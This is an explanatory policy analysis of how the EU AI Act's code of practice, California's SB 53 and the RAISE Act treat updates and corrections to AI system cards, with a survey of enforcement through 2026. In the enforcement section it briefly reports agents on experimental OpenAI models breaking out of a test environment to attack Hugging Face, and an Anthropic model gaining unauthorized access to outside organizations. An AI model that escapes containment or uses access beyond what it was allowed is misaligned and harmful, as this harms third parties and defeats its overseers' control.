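The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

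The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement starts a year after that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Hill (2025) explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the rules become enforceable in August 2027 for models already on the market.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to keep their technical documentation up to date, including when they release a new version of the same model. They must also keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, and protect the documentation from unintended changes.

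This documentation is close to the archive that readers of system cards lack, but the public has no right to see it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it. Companies that build products on the model receive the relevant parts of the latest version. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, and should normally receive it within 14 days. A European company whose product, like Bike4Mind's, depends on someone else's model would therefore have a better source than a saved copy of the card. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information.

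The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further but covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. For each such model, a developer that has signed the chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable, how the developer tested the model and what safeguards it uses.

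A signatory must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The examples in the code include most of the ways a card can go out of date or turn out to be wrong:

- further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer has materially changed what the model can do
- people are using the model in materially different ways
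- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new developments suggest that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate

The last example could cover discovering an error in the original tests. Small mistakes don't count, because they leave the overall argument intact.

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or another exception applies.

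Every updated report must contain a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the report, with a version number and a date. The company must give the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The company can take up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith.

The public may get much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report, and of any updates, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but the code does not require it to include the changelog. The AI Office could therefore know what a company corrected while readers of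 the public card saw only the new text.

### What companies have promised

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework binding, so a company could create a duty to correct its cards by promising in the framework to do so. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that companies choose their own rules but then have to follow them. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, because a voluntary changelog earns goodwill, but if the framework promises one, a missed entry could lead to a penalty.

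OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework for SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. On the page introducing it, OpenAI lists model reporting and framework updates among its subjects. Forlini's article links to an OpenAI web page about the GPT-5.6 preview whose address ends in "change-log", which may mean the company is also getting better at recording changes to individual cards.

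At the time of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic decided whether a model needed comprehensive new evaluations based on how far it had advanced beyond the last model that underwent them. A rule like this limits unnecessary testing, but it would be a poor guide to when a system card needs updating, because a company could withdraw a safeguard or discover a serious error in its results without training the model further.

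Anthropic's public changelogs go beyond what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code requires, but a developer that hasn't committed to keeping a changelog can stop at any time.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusations under SB 53 concerned missing or inconsistent statements in system cards. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. According to the safety report, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model was both highly capable at hacking and able to work independently for long periods.

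OpenAI used one model's system card to explain a policy that applies to all its models. If the explanation materially changed the policy, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification. OpenAI had no such duty if the explanation only restated what the policy had always meant, though people who read only the framework could still misunderstand the policy.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations. OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and that its older Preparedness Framework was still the basis for managing the most serious risks.

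OpenAI could help readers by adding the tiers to the cards now. Doing so might not help OpenAI legally, because large developers must publish their risk summaries by the day of release. It could even look like an admission that the cards should have included the tiers from the start.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has focused instead on a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

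The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, partly with assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. System cards are full of similar assurances. A developer can evidently be sued over its safety statements under laws much older than SB 53, and the good-faith exception in SB 53 applies only to that law's ban.

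The European Commission gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Companies whose models have systemic risk received additional questions.

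In October, a senior Commission official disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

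None of these cases is known to involve a correction to a published card, so nobody has tested how a court or regulator would treat a correction.

### How the rules would apply to o1 and Fable 5

OpenAI added the section on checkpoints to the o1 card in December 2024, before any of these duties existed. The EU's duties began more than seven months later, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The table shows what each set of rules would have required if it had applied then, and what it would require for the Fable 5 safeguard that Anthropic replaced in June 2026. It assumes that both models are large enough to qualify and that both companies follow the EU code.

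| Rules | Section added to the o1 card | Replacement of Fable 5's hidden safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing in June 2026, and probably nothing once the act is in force |
| EU code | Updated records, and an updated filing if the older checkpoint seriously weakened the argument that the risks were acceptable | Updated records, but probably no immediate filing |

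None of the rules would clearly have required a public notice in either case. OpenAI's footnote and Anthropic's changelog entry, whatever their faults, gave readers more information than the law would have required.

SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the o1 card by the day of release, which it did. Someone could argue that the card's mention of "a final sweep before model launch" misled readers about which checkpoint OpenAI had tested. OpenAI would presumably answer that it wrote this in good faith.

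Under the EU code, a Model Report must describe how the company ran its evaluations and how the scores compare across versions of the model. OpenAI would therefore have had to explain the different checkpoints to the AI Office in its first filing, two weeks before the public learned about them.

The version of o1 that OpenAI released on December 17 is harder to judge than the added section because the model itself had changed. In California, OpenAI would have had to publish a new report only if the change met its own framework's definition of substantial. In the EU, it would have had to complete a new risk assessment before the release if the extra post-training had materially changed the model's abilities. The rise in its SWE-bench Verified score might count as a material change, but the code doesn't specify how large a change must be.

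Anthropic replaced the hidden Fable 5 safeguard without changing the underlying model, so it probably would not have to treat the result as a substantially modified version, though that depends on the company's framework. The safeguard was also meant to limit help with building frontier language models, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

The EU's definition is broader because the code's description of loss of control includes risks from AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI models. The AI Office could therefore reasonably count the safeguard as a protection against systemic risk. Signatories must keep a detailed, current description of such protections and show it to the office on request. They would need a new filing only if the visible version made the risks harder to justify, and there is no obvious reason it would.

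Anthropic's change to the biology classifiers that August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, is a better test of the EU rules. If the new classifiers let through materially more requests that are dangerous, as well as more harmless ones, Anthropic would have needed to update its Model Report before introducing them. The AI Office can ask Anthropic whether they do, which readers can't tell from the public card.

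### Whether liability discourages detailed cards

Developers might respond to penalties for false statements by publishing less. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments, whereas the Fable 5 card has more than 300 pages, and every additional claim about catastrophic risk could later prove false. A company lawyer might reasonably advise cutting the card to the legal minimum, and might also advise against correcting an error, because the correction would be evidence that the original statement was wrong. One reply is that the law could protect developers who correct their mistakes in good faith. Neither the argument nor the reply has a known author.

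California legislators reduced the risk for developers when they amended SB 53. The amendments added a good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

There is little sign so far that liability has made cards shorter. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic published the Fable 5 card and when it disclosed the errors in how it had trained its models. But California has not yet penalized anyone over a card, and companies may become more cautious if it does.

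The concern about corrections is more convincing than the one about length. To use the good-faith exception, a developer must show that its statement was both honest and reasonable, and a frank account of an error can make that harder. For example, Redwood Research's estimate that a few hours of work would have exposed Anthropic's scoring error could support a claim in a lawsuit that the original statement was careless. A developer that said nothing would be less likely to face such a claim.

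Signatories to the EU code recognize that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Lawmakers could extend this principle to system cards by providing that a prompt, dated correction that shows both the old and new text does not count as evidence that the developer broke the law.

The protection would have to be narrow. If it covered statements the developer knew were false, the developer could publish a reassuring card at launch, when most people read it, and correct it a month later without consequences. It should also cover only the correction itself, so that a regulator could still use other evidence to show that the original testing was careless. It would work best alongside a duty to correct serious errors, since a developer that can safely stay silent may still prefer to do so.
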